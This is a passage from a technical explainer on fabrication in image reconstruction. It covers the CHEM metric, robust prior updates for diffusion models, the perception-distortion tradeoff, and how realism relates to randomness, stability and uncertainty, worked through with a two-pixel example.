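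CHEM, the measure that Li and colleagues introduced, works on patterns instead of pixels. It uses wavelets, or related patterns called shearlets, to split each image into small ripples of different sizes, positions and directions. For each pattern, the program compares a network's output with the true value on a set of calibration images and finds an error range wide enough to contain the true value in, for example, 90% of cases. It then measures how far the true value lies outside that range on new test images. The score is the average of these distances over all patterns and images, with a cap so that one extreme error can't dominate.

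CHEM can show which patterns and regions are most at risk of fabrication. Li and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy can have different CHEM scores, so developers have reason to check both measures before choosing a network. Calculating CHEM requires the true images, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a detail in a new patient's scan is false.

CHEM can also miss common errors. Suppose the error range has the same width for every image and must contain the truth in 90% of cases. If a network gets one pattern wrong by 50 units in 5% of images and exactly right in the rest, a width of zero is enough. The score is the average distance outside the range, which is 5% of 50, or 2.5. If the network makes the same mistake in 20% of images, the range has to widen to 50 units. The truth is then never outside it, so the network gets a perfect score of zero even though it fabricates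 four times as often. Developers can reduce this problem by adapting the width to each image, but only if they can predict which images the network will get wrong.

The score also does not measure whether an error looks realistic. The truth can fall outside the range because of missing texture or an invented galaxy, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the network fabricates.

### Changing the prior step

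Jin and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes neither the measurements nor the trained network. It applies to diffusion methods that alternate between a prior step, in which the network produces a cleaner image, and a measurement step, which corrects that image towards the data. Jin and colleagues argue that the prior step can introduce false content. The measurement step may not remove it where the data constrain the image weakly.

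Their method, Robust Prior Update (RPU), tests whether the prior step would change much if the current image were slightly different.

1. The software computes the prior step from the current image, as usual.
2. It moves the image a small distance in the opposite direction. It may divide this move into several smaller ones, recomputing the direction each time.
3. It computes the prior step again from the new position.
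4. It returns to the original image and applies the step from the new position there.
5. It corrects the result towards the measurements by the usual rule.

The distance in the second operation increases with the noise level, so the software tests a wider neighbourhood in the noisy early stages than near the end. Each round requires at least two evaluations of the network, compared with one in the original method.

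Jin and colleagues added RPU to diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a widely used method, and tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces for each of three tasks. One task was to fill a square hole covering about a quarter of the picture, and the other two involved blurred faces. RPU improved both the signal-to-noise ratio and LPIPS in all three. In one blurred face, DPS had drawn part of a pair of glasses and a detail of the mouth that the data did not support.

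They also asked people to choose between the two methods' results. For the faces with a hole, RPU won 91.9% of the comparisons in which a majority preferred one method. When the judges could see the true photograph, it won 91.1%. Both percentages exclude ties, so RPU's share of all comparisons may be lower. Ties were common when Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on blurred pictures of general subjects, but RPU still won more often than the other method.

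These results concern only one kind of prior error. RPU changes how the software applies the prior but not what the network has learned, so it adds no information about a disease that was missing from the training data. It also does not strengthen the consistency step, so it can reduce contradictions only by giving that step a better image to correct. The judges preferred its faces, which means that it filled the hole with something closer to the truth, but the measurements contained none of the missing pixels, and the judges did not count the false details that remained.

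RPU can't settle undetermined details, and in the two-pixel example it may replace one unsupported guess with another. Suppose the reading is 10, the prior is correct, and the noise in each pixel of the current image has a standard deviation of 2. From (4.7, 5.3), the best estimate of the clean object is (6.7, 3.3), so the ordinary prior step moves towards a bright left pixel. RPU might then test (4.4, 5.6), where this small change shifts the best estimate to (3.1, 6.9), and it would step towards a bright right pixel instead. But both estimates sum to 10, so the measurement gives no reason to prefer the new direction to the old one.

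## The tradeoff between realism and accuracy

The argument that fabrication is unavoidable depends on the assumption that the software returns a complete, realistic image. Developers choose to meet that condition, which makes the image less accurate. In the two-pixel example, the most accurate answer, (9, 1), is not a possible object, so software that returns a possible object has a larger error.

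Super-resolution researchers saw the same conflict in practice. The enlargements that looked most natural often scored worse on accuracy than blurrier ones. Many researchers blamed the accuracy measures and looked for better ones, but Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no choice of measure removes the conflict.

### The perception-distortion function

Distortion is the average difference between the reconstruction and the true object, by whatever measure of difference one prefers. To define perceptual quality, Blau and Michaeli imagine an observer who sees either a real image or a reconstruction, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The best possible success rate is

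½ + ½ × (total variation distance between the two distributions)

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 when reconstructions and real images have the same distribution, so the observer can only guess, and 1 when the two distributions never overlap, so the observer is always right. Other divergences can replace it if they are zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise.

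The perception-distortion function gives the smallest divergence that any method can achieve without exceeding a distortion of D:

P(D) = minimum of d(p_X, p_X̂) over all methods with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the true object, X̂ the reconstruction, p_X and p_X̂ their distributions, d the divergence, Δ the measure of difference, and E the average.

The whole function is easy to work out for the two-pixel instrument, using squared error and total variation. Software that always returns (9, 1) has an expected error of 18, and the observer always spots it. If it returns (10, 0) in 90% of runs and (9, 1) in the rest, its error rises only to 19.8, while the observer's success rate falls to 55%. To reduce the observer to chance, it must replace the remaining (9, 1) answers with (0, 10), which has an expected error of 180, so the total rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 180 = 36. Straight lines between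 these three points complete the curve. The first nine tenths of the gain in realism adds 1.8 to the error, and the last tenth adds another 16.2.

Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows and that, for most divergences in use, it is convex, meaning it bends the way this example does. Raising the limit on distortion only adds methods to choose from, so the lowest achievable divergence cannot increase. To show convexity, any two methods on the curve can be combined into a third that uses one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. Its distortion is the weighted average of theirs, and its output distribution is the same mixture of their output distributions. For these divergences, the mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the two separate divergences. The curve therefore lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points.

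Because the curve is convex, the tradeoff is steepest at the ends. Making an already accurate method slightly more accurate may require giving up a lot of realism, and the reverse holds for an already realistic method. The proof uses no property of Δ, so it applies to squared error, SSIM and any other measure, including future ones. It also allows the curve to be flat, as when the data determine the object and one method can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly realistic.

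### Why perfect realism at most doubles the squared error

A posterior sampler has perfect perceptual quality if its prior is correct, because its outputs follow the same distribution as the objects when taken over all measurements. For a given measurement, the true object and the random draw come independently from the same posterior. Each has the same average squared distance from the posterior mean, and because they are independent, the average squared distance between them is the sum of the two. The sampler's squared error is therefore exactly twice that of the posterior mean, which has the smallest error possible. In the two-pixel example, the posterior mean has an error of 18 and a draw has 36. Doubling the squared error lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 3 decibels (dB).

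This makes two a ceiling, since some other method might match the distribution more cheaply. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. To compute this distance, one pairs up outputs and real images so that the root-mean-square difference between partners is as small as possible. The pairing doesn't have to match an output with the object it came from. The smallest achievable squared error is

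D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

where P is the Wasserstein-2 distance from real images that one is willing to accept, D* is the squared error of the posterior mean, and P* is the distance between the distribution of posterior means and that of real objects.

The formula follows because any method's squared error equals D* plus the average squared distance between its output and the posterior mean. If the outputs must lie within P of the real images, and the posterior means lie P* from the real images, then the outputs must lie at least P* − P from the posterior means. Squaring that distance gives the second term. Freirich and colleagues also showed how to reach the limit by averaging the posterior mean, with a weight of P/P*, and the output of the most accurate method that has perfect perceptual quality.

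A factor of two is the upper limit here as well. Pairing each posterior mean with its own true object is one of the permitted pairings, and its mean squared difference is D*. The best pairing's mean squared difference, P*², can't be larger than that, so D(0) = D* + P*² is at most 2D*.

In the two-pixel case, P* is √18, or 4.24, and perfect realism raises the expected error by the full factor of two. Halfway along the curve, the software averages (9, 1) with a random draw. It returns (9.5, 0.5) nine times in ten and (4.5, 5.5) otherwise, with an expected error of 22.5. These answers are closer to real objects on average than (9, 1) is, which lowers the Wasserstein distance. But neither is an object that can occur, so the imaginary observer would still recognize both as fake.

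### Matching the distribution or matching the posterior

Suppose that a pixel's true value follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the instrument adds independent Gaussian noise, also with variance 1. The reading y then has variance 2. Software that multiplies the reading by a number a has a squared error of

1 + 2a² − 2a

which is smallest at a = 0.5. This is the posterior mean, and its error is 0.5. Its outputs have a variance of only 0.5, half that of the true values, which is the one-pixel version of a washed-out image. Multiplying by 0.707 instead gives the outputs a variance of exactly 1. Their distribution now matches the true one perfectly, and the error is 0.586. A posterior sampler returns y/2 plus fresh noise of variance 0.5, and its error is 1.0.

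Both the rescaled reading and the posterior draw have perfect perceptual quality by Blau and Michaeli's definition, but rescaling adds 17% to the minimum error and drawing from the posterior adds 100%. The gap between the two errors depends on the noise.

| Noise variance | Posterior mean | Rescaled reading | Posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
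| 100 | 0.990 | 1.801 | 1.980 |

Matching the distribution adds almost no error when the data are good. When the data contain almost no information, it adds nearly as much error as a posterior draw does. Freirich and colleagues give a condition under which no method that matches the distribution has lower error than a posterior draw: the data determine some components of the image exactly and provide no information about the others. The two-pixel reading of 10 meets this condition because it fixes the sum of the pixels but not which one is bright. They consider the condition unlikely to hold in most practical problems, so posterior samplers often produce more error than perceptual quality alone requires.

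Rescaling has a defect that the definition does not cover. When the reading is 2, the true values average 1, but the rescaled answer is always 1.41. On average, the answers are too high for every positive reading and too low for every negative one. These biases cancel over the whole population, and the outputs have the right overall distribution, but the answer for a patient with a reading of 2 is still 0.41 too high on average.

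A stricter definition would require the outputs to match the posterior for every measurement separately. Only a posterior sampler can then have perfect realism, and its mean squared error is always twice the minimum. The same doubling occurs in image compression, where the compressed file takes the role of the measurement. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) judges realism separately for each compressed file and finds a 3 dB penalty, which is a factor of two. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reports the same penalty when whole sequences of reconstructed symbols must have the right joint distribution and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

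### The super-resolution comparison

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution algorithms, each enlarging photographs fourfold, by plotting distortion against perceptual quality. They measured perceptual quality with NIQE, a score that compares an image's statistics with those of natural photographs and doesn't need the original image. They measured distortion in six ways, including root-mean-square error, SSIM and a distance between the features that a recognition network computes. In all six plots, no algorithm fell in the corner for high accuracy and high realism, and among the algorithms nearest that corner, the more accurate ones looked less natural.

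Until 2016, every algorithm in the comparison produced relatively accurate but unrealistic images. SRGAN, trained against a second network that learned to tell its outputs from photographs, was among the first to produce realistic but less accurate ones. The most realistic algorithms had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times the lowest in the comparison, close to the predicted doubling of squared error.

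An empty corner in a plot of 16 algorithms could simply mean that nobody had built a better one, so the proof of impossibility has to come from the theorem. The plot also can't show how far the algorithms were from the limit. Freirich and colleagues estimated that distance for 12 algorithms on the same collection of photographs. They treated EDSR, the most accurate network, as if it computed the posterior mean, and compared distributions using the averages and covariances of 1.6 million small patches. No algorithm fell below the estimated curve, but the estimate depends on EDSR, and a more accurate network would lower it.

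They also tested the recipe of averaging two outputs. Blends of EDSR with ESRGAN, a realistic but less accurate network, came closer to the curve than the separate algorithms did. One blend, with 12% EDSR, scored better on perceptual quality than a version of SRGAN and had nearly the same root-mean-square error (18.15, against 18.09 for SRGAN).

### Can one image be realistic?

Perceptual quality in Blau and Michaeli's sense describes a method's outputs as a whole, not any single picture. Software that always returns (10, 0) gives a possible object every time, but it shows the bright pixel on the left too often. The Wasserstein-2 distance between its outputs and the real objects is √20, or 4.47. Software that always returns (9, 1), an impossible object, has a distance of only 4.24, so its perceptual quality is better by this measure.

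Blau and Michaeli found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They mixed 54,000 pictures of digits with 5,400 blank ones, added noise, and computed the most probable original for each noisy picture. All the blanks are identical, so "blank" has a prior probability of 1 in 11, while each particular digit picture has a prior probability of 1 in 59,400. As the noise increased, more of the answers were blank. Each blank answer is realistic on its own, but the answers as a group are not, because too many of them are blank.

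*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) argues that divergences fit human perception badly because people usually look at images one at a time. Viewers quickly notice an unnatural detail in one picture, but they wouldn't notice if all the pictures came from a very large fixed collection. The paper replaces the divergence with a critic, a function that scores individual reconstructions or batches of them. With very large batches, the critic becomes equivalent to comparing distributions.

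It is surprisingly hard to define such a score for a single image, as Theis (2024) explains in *What makes an image realistic?*. Probability doesn't work. If a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, which nobody would accept as a typical result. With a fair coin, all sequences of the same length are equally probable, so probability can't separate a suspicious one from an ordinary one. Theis proposes

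U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where P(x) is the probability of the data x and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 and the program is very short, so U is large. An ordinary sequence has no short program, and its U is close to zero. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, so Theis offers the formula as a standard for judging practical scores.

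The second premise of the argument about fabrication requires only that each image look possible, not that each kind of object appear at the right frequency. In the two-pixel case, meeting that requirement raises the smallest achievable error from 18 to 20. The other 16 units of added error come from getting the frequencies right, which a person who sees one image can't check.

Reproducing features at their true frequency can also add false details. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a lesion that leaves no trace in the data. If software always draws healthy tissue, even an ideal observer could tell its outputs from real scans only 50.05% of the time. A posterior sampler removes this difference by drawing lesions at the correct rate, but it has to choose at random which patients get them. Among a million patients, it would on average draw lesions in 999 healthy people and miss 999 of the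 1,000 real ones.

### What distortion does not count

Blau and Michaeli's theorem covers every distortion measure, but they found that the tradeoff tends to be less severe for measures that capture what an image shows, such as distances between a recognition network's features. Squared error does not capture this well. A sharp picture of a lawn with each blade of grass slightly out of place can have a larger squared error than a smooth green blur, although most people would call the sharp picture the better likeness.

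Realistic reconstructions lose less accuracy when the error measure ignores differences that the data leave open. In the extreme case, a measure that compared only the sum of the two pixels would give (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same score. A random draw would then add no error, and the tradeoff would vanish. That is reasonable if the pixels are grass, but if the bright pixel is a tumour, its location matters and the measure ignores it.

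Squared error counts the misplaced pixel, but it doesn't distinguish a false detail from a blur. Four answers to a reading of 10 show how far the quantities can diverge.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Observer's best success rate | How often it shows a realistic falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | 18 | 100% | 0% |
| Always (10, 0) | 20 | 55% | 10% |
| Random draw | 36 | 50% | 18% |
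| Always (5, 5) | 50 | 100% | 0% |

A developer who compared only squared errors would prefer (10, 0) to (5, 5), although only (10, 0) ever fabricates.

A small false lesion can add less to the measured error of an image than a slight error everywhere, as Kim and colleagues found with slightly blurred images. Suppose software adds a false lesion of 5 by 5 pixels, 50 grey levels brighter than the true tissue, to an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The mean squared error rises by 0.95. An error of one grey level in every pixel, which nobody would notice, raises it by 1.

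Low distortion doesn't guarantee that an image is free of fabrication either, because the average of two possible objects can resemble a third. Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy should come before appearance, and the posterior mean is the most accurate choice. But if there is a 30% chance of a lesion 100 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and otherwise no lesion, the posterior mean shows a spot 30 levels brighter. A radiologist may recognise a blur in a photograph-like image, but could easily take this spot for a real, fainter lesion.

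### From a design decision to a setting

Developers once had to choose a balance between accuracy and realism before training. Blau and Michaeli trained a series of denoisers to minimise distortion plus a weighted penalty for looking unlike real images. As they raised the weight, the outputs became sharper but less accurate, and they had to train a new network for each weight. Freirich and colleagues cover the range by blending the outputs of two networks, and newer methods need only one network.

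A diffusion model adds a little random noise at each step of a reconstruction. In *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), the user multiplies the variance of that noise by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 leads to the posterior mean, and a factor of 1 leads to a posterior draw. If the posterior is Gaussian, a factor of 0.25 gives 1.25 times the minimum squared error. The paper proves that, in this Gaussian case, no method does better when one judges realism separately for each measurement.

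*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) uses a network that learns how an image moves from pure noise at time 0 to a clean picture at time 1. An ordinary denoiser takes the direction at the current time s and follows it in a straight line to time 1, which gives the posterior mean. A flow map supplies the average direction between s and a later time t, which the user chooses. For the pixel with unit variance and unit noise, s is 0.5. Setting t = 0.5 multiplies the reading by 0.5 and gives a squared error of 0.5. The multiplier and error rise to 0.618 and 0.528 at t = 0.75, and to 0.707 and 0.586 at t = 1. The paper proves that, for Gaussian signals with the same variance in every direction, varying t exactly follows the best possible tradeoff curve between realism and accuracy.

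For other inverse problems, they alternate the denoiser with steps towards the data. On pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the accurate end to the realistic end lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 24.99 to 23.23 dB, or roughly 50% more squared error. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares sets of images through a network's features and is lower for more realistic sets, improved from 13.49 to 9.11. In these problems the setting no longer controls realism alone, because it also affects how well the result fits the measurements. When the missing pixels formed a solid square, the tradeoff curve became irregular near the realistic end.

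In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first compute the most probable reconstruction, then add noise to it and run a posterior sampler from there. The more noise they add, the closer the result comes to an ordinary posterior draw. They tested a version of the method on 100 everyday photographs. When they enlarged images fourfold, adding noise lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 25.03 to 24.49 dB and improved the FID from 107.57 to 87.20. But when they filled in missing pixels, adding noise worsened both scores, lowering the ratio from 28.14 to 27.22 dB and raising the FID from 61.35 to 92.23. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low measurement noise, which leaves few plausible images to choose from. Real samplers are also imperfect, so adding noise to make an image more realistic may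 reduce accuracy without improving realism.

This method can fabricate even at the accurate end of the tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues substitute the most probable reconstruction for the posterior mean, and their supporting theorem assumes a posterior with a single peak. The two-pixel posterior has two peaks, so there the method would start from (10, 0) and could fabricate before the user asks for any realism.

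Similar controls are appearing in networks trained specifically for restoration. *Disentangling Generation and Regression in Stochastic Interpolants for Controllable Image Restoration* (2026) describes a single model that separates predicting the average image from generating detail. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) uses one number to adjust an enlarged image between faithful and realistic, though this requires extra components and slows the computation. The number applies to the whole picture, but the paper suggests letting it vary by region. A photographer could then ask for crisp grass but leave a number plate blurred, since an invented digit could identify the wrong car.

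## What realism costs in randomness, stability and uncertainty

Realism has drawbacks besides reduced accuracy. Software that always fits the data and is perfectly realistic must choose among the possible objects at random. A fixed rule can come close to meeting both requirements, but only if its answer changes sharply when the measurements change slightly.

### Why perfect realism requires randomness

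*Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2023) proved that for noiseless measurements, a posterior sampler is the only data-consistent method with perfect perceptual quality. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Software that ignored the measurements and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality, and A⁺y fits noiseless data exactly.

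The proof needs only Bayes' rule. Without noise, an object x can produce only one measurement, y. Data-consistent software can therefore return x only when the measurement is y, so it returns x with an overall probability of P(y) × P(output is x | y). For perfect perceptual quality, this must equal the probability of x among real objects, which is P(y) × P(x | y). Dividing both by P(y) leaves

P(output is x | y) = P(x | y)

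so the software must return each object with exactly its posterior probability.

A fixed rule always gives the same output for y, so it can't meet this requirement unless the data determine the object. The theorem also affects methods that match the distribution of real images and have less error than a posterior draw. When the data contain no noise, some of these methods' outputs won't fit the data.

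In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) extended the idea of consistency to noisy data. If an instrument adds independent noise to the object, subtracting the output from the measurement should leave a remainder with the same distribution as the noise and no relation to the output. In the earlier example of a single pixel, the true value and the noise both have a variance of 1. Multiplying the reading by 0.707 gives outputs with the right distribution, but the remainder is always 0.293 times the reading. Its variance is 0.17 instead of 1, and it rises and falls with the output, so some of the noise is still in the image.

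The expected squared error of this rescaled answer also varies with the reading. It is 0.5 for a reading of 0 and grows with the square of the reading. Beyond readings of about 3.4 in either direction, it exceeds the posterior draw's error, which is 1.0 for every reading. Fewer than 2% of readings are that extreme, so the rescaled answer has a low average error partly because its largest errors fall on rare readings.

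### Imitating randomness with a fixed rule

Many users still want a fixed answer. Ohayon and colleagues point out that doctors don't want different interpretations from the same scan and usually want a single best image for a diagnosis. Networks that give one output are also simpler to train. They can approach perfect realism and consistency if they use tiny differences between measurements in place of random numbers.

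Suppose the two-pixel instrument has slight noise, and its readings scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The software could check the second decimal place of each reading and return (0, 10) if that digit is 7 and (10, 0) otherwise. It would then return each object as often as it actually occurs, and every output would fit the data to within the noise. But a change of 0.01 in the reading could move the answer by 14.1, more than 1,400 times as much. The second decimal place is unrelated to the object, so this rule is wrong 18% of the time, as often as a random draw.

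Ohayon and colleagues proved that every fixed rule has this problem if the data are ambiguous. They measure instability by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest amplification that the rule ever applies. To measure realism and consistency together, they pair each output with its measurement and each real object with its measurement. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of these two kinds of pair. It is zero only for a posterior sampler. For any fixed rule with W below a chosen limit,

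L ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that depend on the problem and on the limit. As W approaches zero, L grows without bound.

The proof starts from a measurement that could have come from either of two objects at least β apart. If W is small, then for each object, the rule must return something close to it for some measurement within a constant times √W of the original. This margin is needed because a small average distance still allows a few larger ones. So two almost identical measurements have outputs almost β apart, and dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the measurements gives the bound.

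In the tradeoff described in *The troublesome kernel*, instability comes from reconstructing two particular objects accurately, so a method can avoid the instability by giving up accuracy on one of them. The newer bound applies no matter how inaccurate the method is.

Ohayon and colleagues had already worked through an example in their 2023 paper. An object consists of two independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the instrument records only the first. As the first number increases, the software's answer for the second zigzags regularly between 0 and 1. With 50 zigzags, the slope is 100, and the Wasserstein distance between outputs and real objects is at most 0.004. But the answer for the second number is still a guess, with an expected squared error of 1/6, twice that of always answering 0.5.

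The theorem doesn't give the size of m₁ for photographs or scans, so it can't predict how unstable a given network will be. A large Lipschitz constant could also come from a single unusual measurement. Experiments are needed to show whether the effect matters for ordinary images.

### Tests on photographs and faces

Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 networks that enlarge photographs fourfold, using 100 test photographs and three ways of producing the small input pictures. They changed each pixel of a small picture by at most one grey level, choosing the changes to alter the output as much as possible. They divided the size of the change in the output by the size of the change in the input and averaged this ratio over all the pictures. To estimate realism and consistency together, they computed a version of the FID on 46,500 pairs of patches, each pair containing a piece of the small picture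 and the matching piece of the large one.

For all three kinds of small picture, the networks with better scores on these pairs tended to be more unstable. The main plots leave out networks far from this trend, but an appendix includes them. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for instability and so allows a badly designed network to be both unstable and unrealistic.

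They also tested how an attacker could exploit this instability. They shrank 1,000 portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a network that produces realistic faces by a fixed rule. A second program classified 63.3% of the restored faces as female, close to the 61.2% for the original portraits. The share rose to 72.2% after they made barely visible changes to the small pictures, designed to make the restored faces look female. GFPGAN had added features such as makeup and jewellery. For comparison, they trained a network called RRDB on the same images to minimise pixel errors, which makes its faces blurrier. The same kind of attack changed the share of RRDB's faces classified as female only slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%.

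These two networks differ in more than realism, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of randomness. Ohayon and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2023. They trained four versions of one network to fill in the top three quarters of a face from the bottom quarter. Two versions received random numbers as an extra input and two did not. In each pair, they also trained one version to resist small changes in the visible quarter. All four copied that quarter into their output, so they were perfectly consistent.

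| Version | FID (lower is better) | Stability in dB (higher is better) | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.37 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, trained for stability | 39.09 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Random | 14.10 | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| Random, trained for stability | 19.27 | 26.2 | 0.105 |

The stability column compares a network's outputs before and after an attack on its input. Training for stability made the fixed network far less realistic. The random network became just as stable and lost much less realism, although its FID still rose by more than a third. In a similar test on super-resolution, the stable fixed network always had the worst FID, and the gap widened as the enlargement factor rose from 4 to 16. This fits the theory, because a higher factor leaves more possible faces for each small picture, and a stable fixed rule can show only a few of them.

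More recent tests support the link between randomness and stability, with exceptions. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that restore damaged faces, keeping the random numbers the same before and after each attack. On 3,000 pictures, three networks that restore the face directly (GFPGAN, CodeFormer and RestoreFormer++) amplified the changes by 1.8 to 3.0 times on average. Three samplers that start from random noise and use the damaged picture as a guide averaged 0.2 to 0.9 times. But ELIR, which also adds random noise, averaged 12.8 times, so randomness alone doesn't make a network stable.

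These samplers also lost some realism when they were made more stable. Hotegni and colleagues redesigned the most stable of the three and reduced its largest observed amplification from 0.95 to 0.56, but its FID worsened from 40.24 to 57.04 and its signal-to-noise ratio fell by 2.32 dB. The theorem about fixed rules doesn't require this loss, so a better design might avoid it.

A fixed rule can be very stable if it doesn't have to be perfectly realistic. The posterior mean for the single noisy pixel multiplies the reading by 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, built denoising networks with Lipschitz constants provably below 1. These networks still perform worse than the best unconstrained ones, but by a smaller margin than earlier networks with similar guarantees did.

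### The uncertainty-perception theorem

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, studied how realism affects the spread of a method's errors. They measure this spread by entropy power, which for an error with d pixels is

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread out. For a single Gaussian number, N equals the variance. For other distributions, it is the variance of Gaussian noise, equally strong in every pixel, that has the same entropy.

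The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the true object once the measurement is known. No method can have errors with a smaller entropy power than this. Cohen and colleagues then ask how small it can be if the outputs must also be realistic. Unlike Blau and Michaeli, or Zilberstein and colleagues, they judge realism separately for each measurement, so perfect realism means matching the posterior. They allow a divergence of up to P between the two distributions and prove that the smallest achievable entropy power, U(P), satisfies

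η(P) × inherent uncertainty ≤ U(P)

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

The factor η is 1 when realism doesn't matter and rises to 2 when it must be perfect. The theorem also gives an upper limit on U(P), which equals the lower limit if the posterior is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

The doubling occurs because, with perfect realism, the error is the difference between two independent draws from the same posterior, one of which is the true object. By a standard inequality in information theory, the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent quantities is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers. The noisy pixel has a posterior variance of 0.5, so the entropy power of the error is 0.5 for the posterior mean and 1.0 for a posterior draw. Cohen and colleagues also show that for unbiased methods, the squared error per pixel is never smaller than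 the entropy power of the error. Their theorem therefore offers another explanation for the tradeoff between realism and accuracy.

They conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for larger images. For P = 1, η rises from 1.04 with one pixel to 1.75 with 100 and 1.97 with 10,000. But the divergence they use adds up over independent pixels, so holding P at 1 requires much more realism per pixel in a large image. If P grows in proportion to the number of pixels, η doesn't change.

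The super-resolution tests compared algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold, including EDSR, ESRGAN and several diffusion models. The inpainting tests compared diffusion models. In both tasks, no algorithm had both low uncertainty and high realism scores, and higher uncertainty generally went with larger errors.

These tests provide only indirect support. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues substituted an upper limit computed from the variances and correlations of the errors. This substitute is closely related to squared error, so the two would tend to rise together even if the theorem were false. They also estimated entropy directly on patches of 9 by 9 pixels and found similar trends.

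The substitute can also rank algorithms differently from the definition. Adding a constant to an error changes its size but not its entropy. A fixed rule always returns the same image for a given measurement, so its error is that image minus the true object, and the error has exactly the inherent uncertainty. By the definition, EDSR and ESRGAN therefore have the same entropy power, although one produces blurry images and the other sharp ones, and so does software that always returns a black square.

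### When the entropy power is zero

Entropy power can also be zero when the data leave an important question open. In the two-pixel example, the posterior consists of two separate points, which have no area, so its entropy power is zero, and so is twice that value. The theorem therefore allows perfect realism with no uncertainty, although a posterior draw puts the bright pixel on the wrong side 18% of the time.

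Making the objects slightly variable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the posterior consists of two clouds around (10, 0) and (0, 10), each with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. The inherent uncertainty is about 0.00014, and the errors of a posterior draw have an entropy power of about 0.00036. If the clouds shrink to a tenth of their width, both numbers fall by a factor of 100, but the draw is still in the wrong cloud 18% of the time, and its squared error is still about 36.

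The same difficulty arises when the posterior lies on a line or another thin surface. If the two pixels could have any positive values that add up to 10, the possible objects would form a line, which has no area, so the entropy power would again be zero. Noiseless data always confine the possible objects in this way, because they rule out every object that doesn't reproduce the measurements exactly. For an enlargement factor of 4, each measured mean removes one of the 16 dimensions of its patch.

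Cohen and colleagues write the measurement as a noiseless function of the object, but they also assume that the posterior has a density and that the entropies are finite. These assumptions conflict for problems such as noiseless super-resolution. The lower bound still holds there if one counts the entropy power as zero, but it is uninformative. A sensible measure for these problems would have to count the alternatives or measure the distance between them, as kernel size does.

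### Realism and truth

Realism depends on how often each kind of image appears, while an image is true if it matches its own object. In the two-pixel example, different software is best for each goal. Suppose an instrument measures 1,000 objects in the usual proportions.

| True object | Number of objects | Correct if the software always answers (10, 0) | Correct if it draws from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
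| (10, 0) | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 820 |

Always answering (10, 0) is wrong 10% of the time and never shows the rare object. Drawing from the posterior shows both objects at their true rates but is wrong 18% of the time. For every 1,000 reconstructions, it gets 10 of the rare objects right and makes 90 more errors on the common ones. Only 10 of the 100 images in which it shows a bright right pixel are correct.

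Estimating the rare object's frequency by counting images would give 10% from the draws and zero from the fixed answer. But the 10% comes from the prior, so it would be wrong if the prior were wrong.

A random draw from the posterior is wrong at most twice as often as the best single guess. If the most probable object has probability p, always choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a draw is wrong with probability at most 1 − p², which is no more than 2(1 − p). Jalal and colleagues proved a more general version for random measurements. If some method gets within a certain distance of the truth with failure rate δ, a posterior sampler can achieve similar accuracy with a failure rate of at most a constant times δ, although it may need somewhat more measurements.

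### One image or a fuller report

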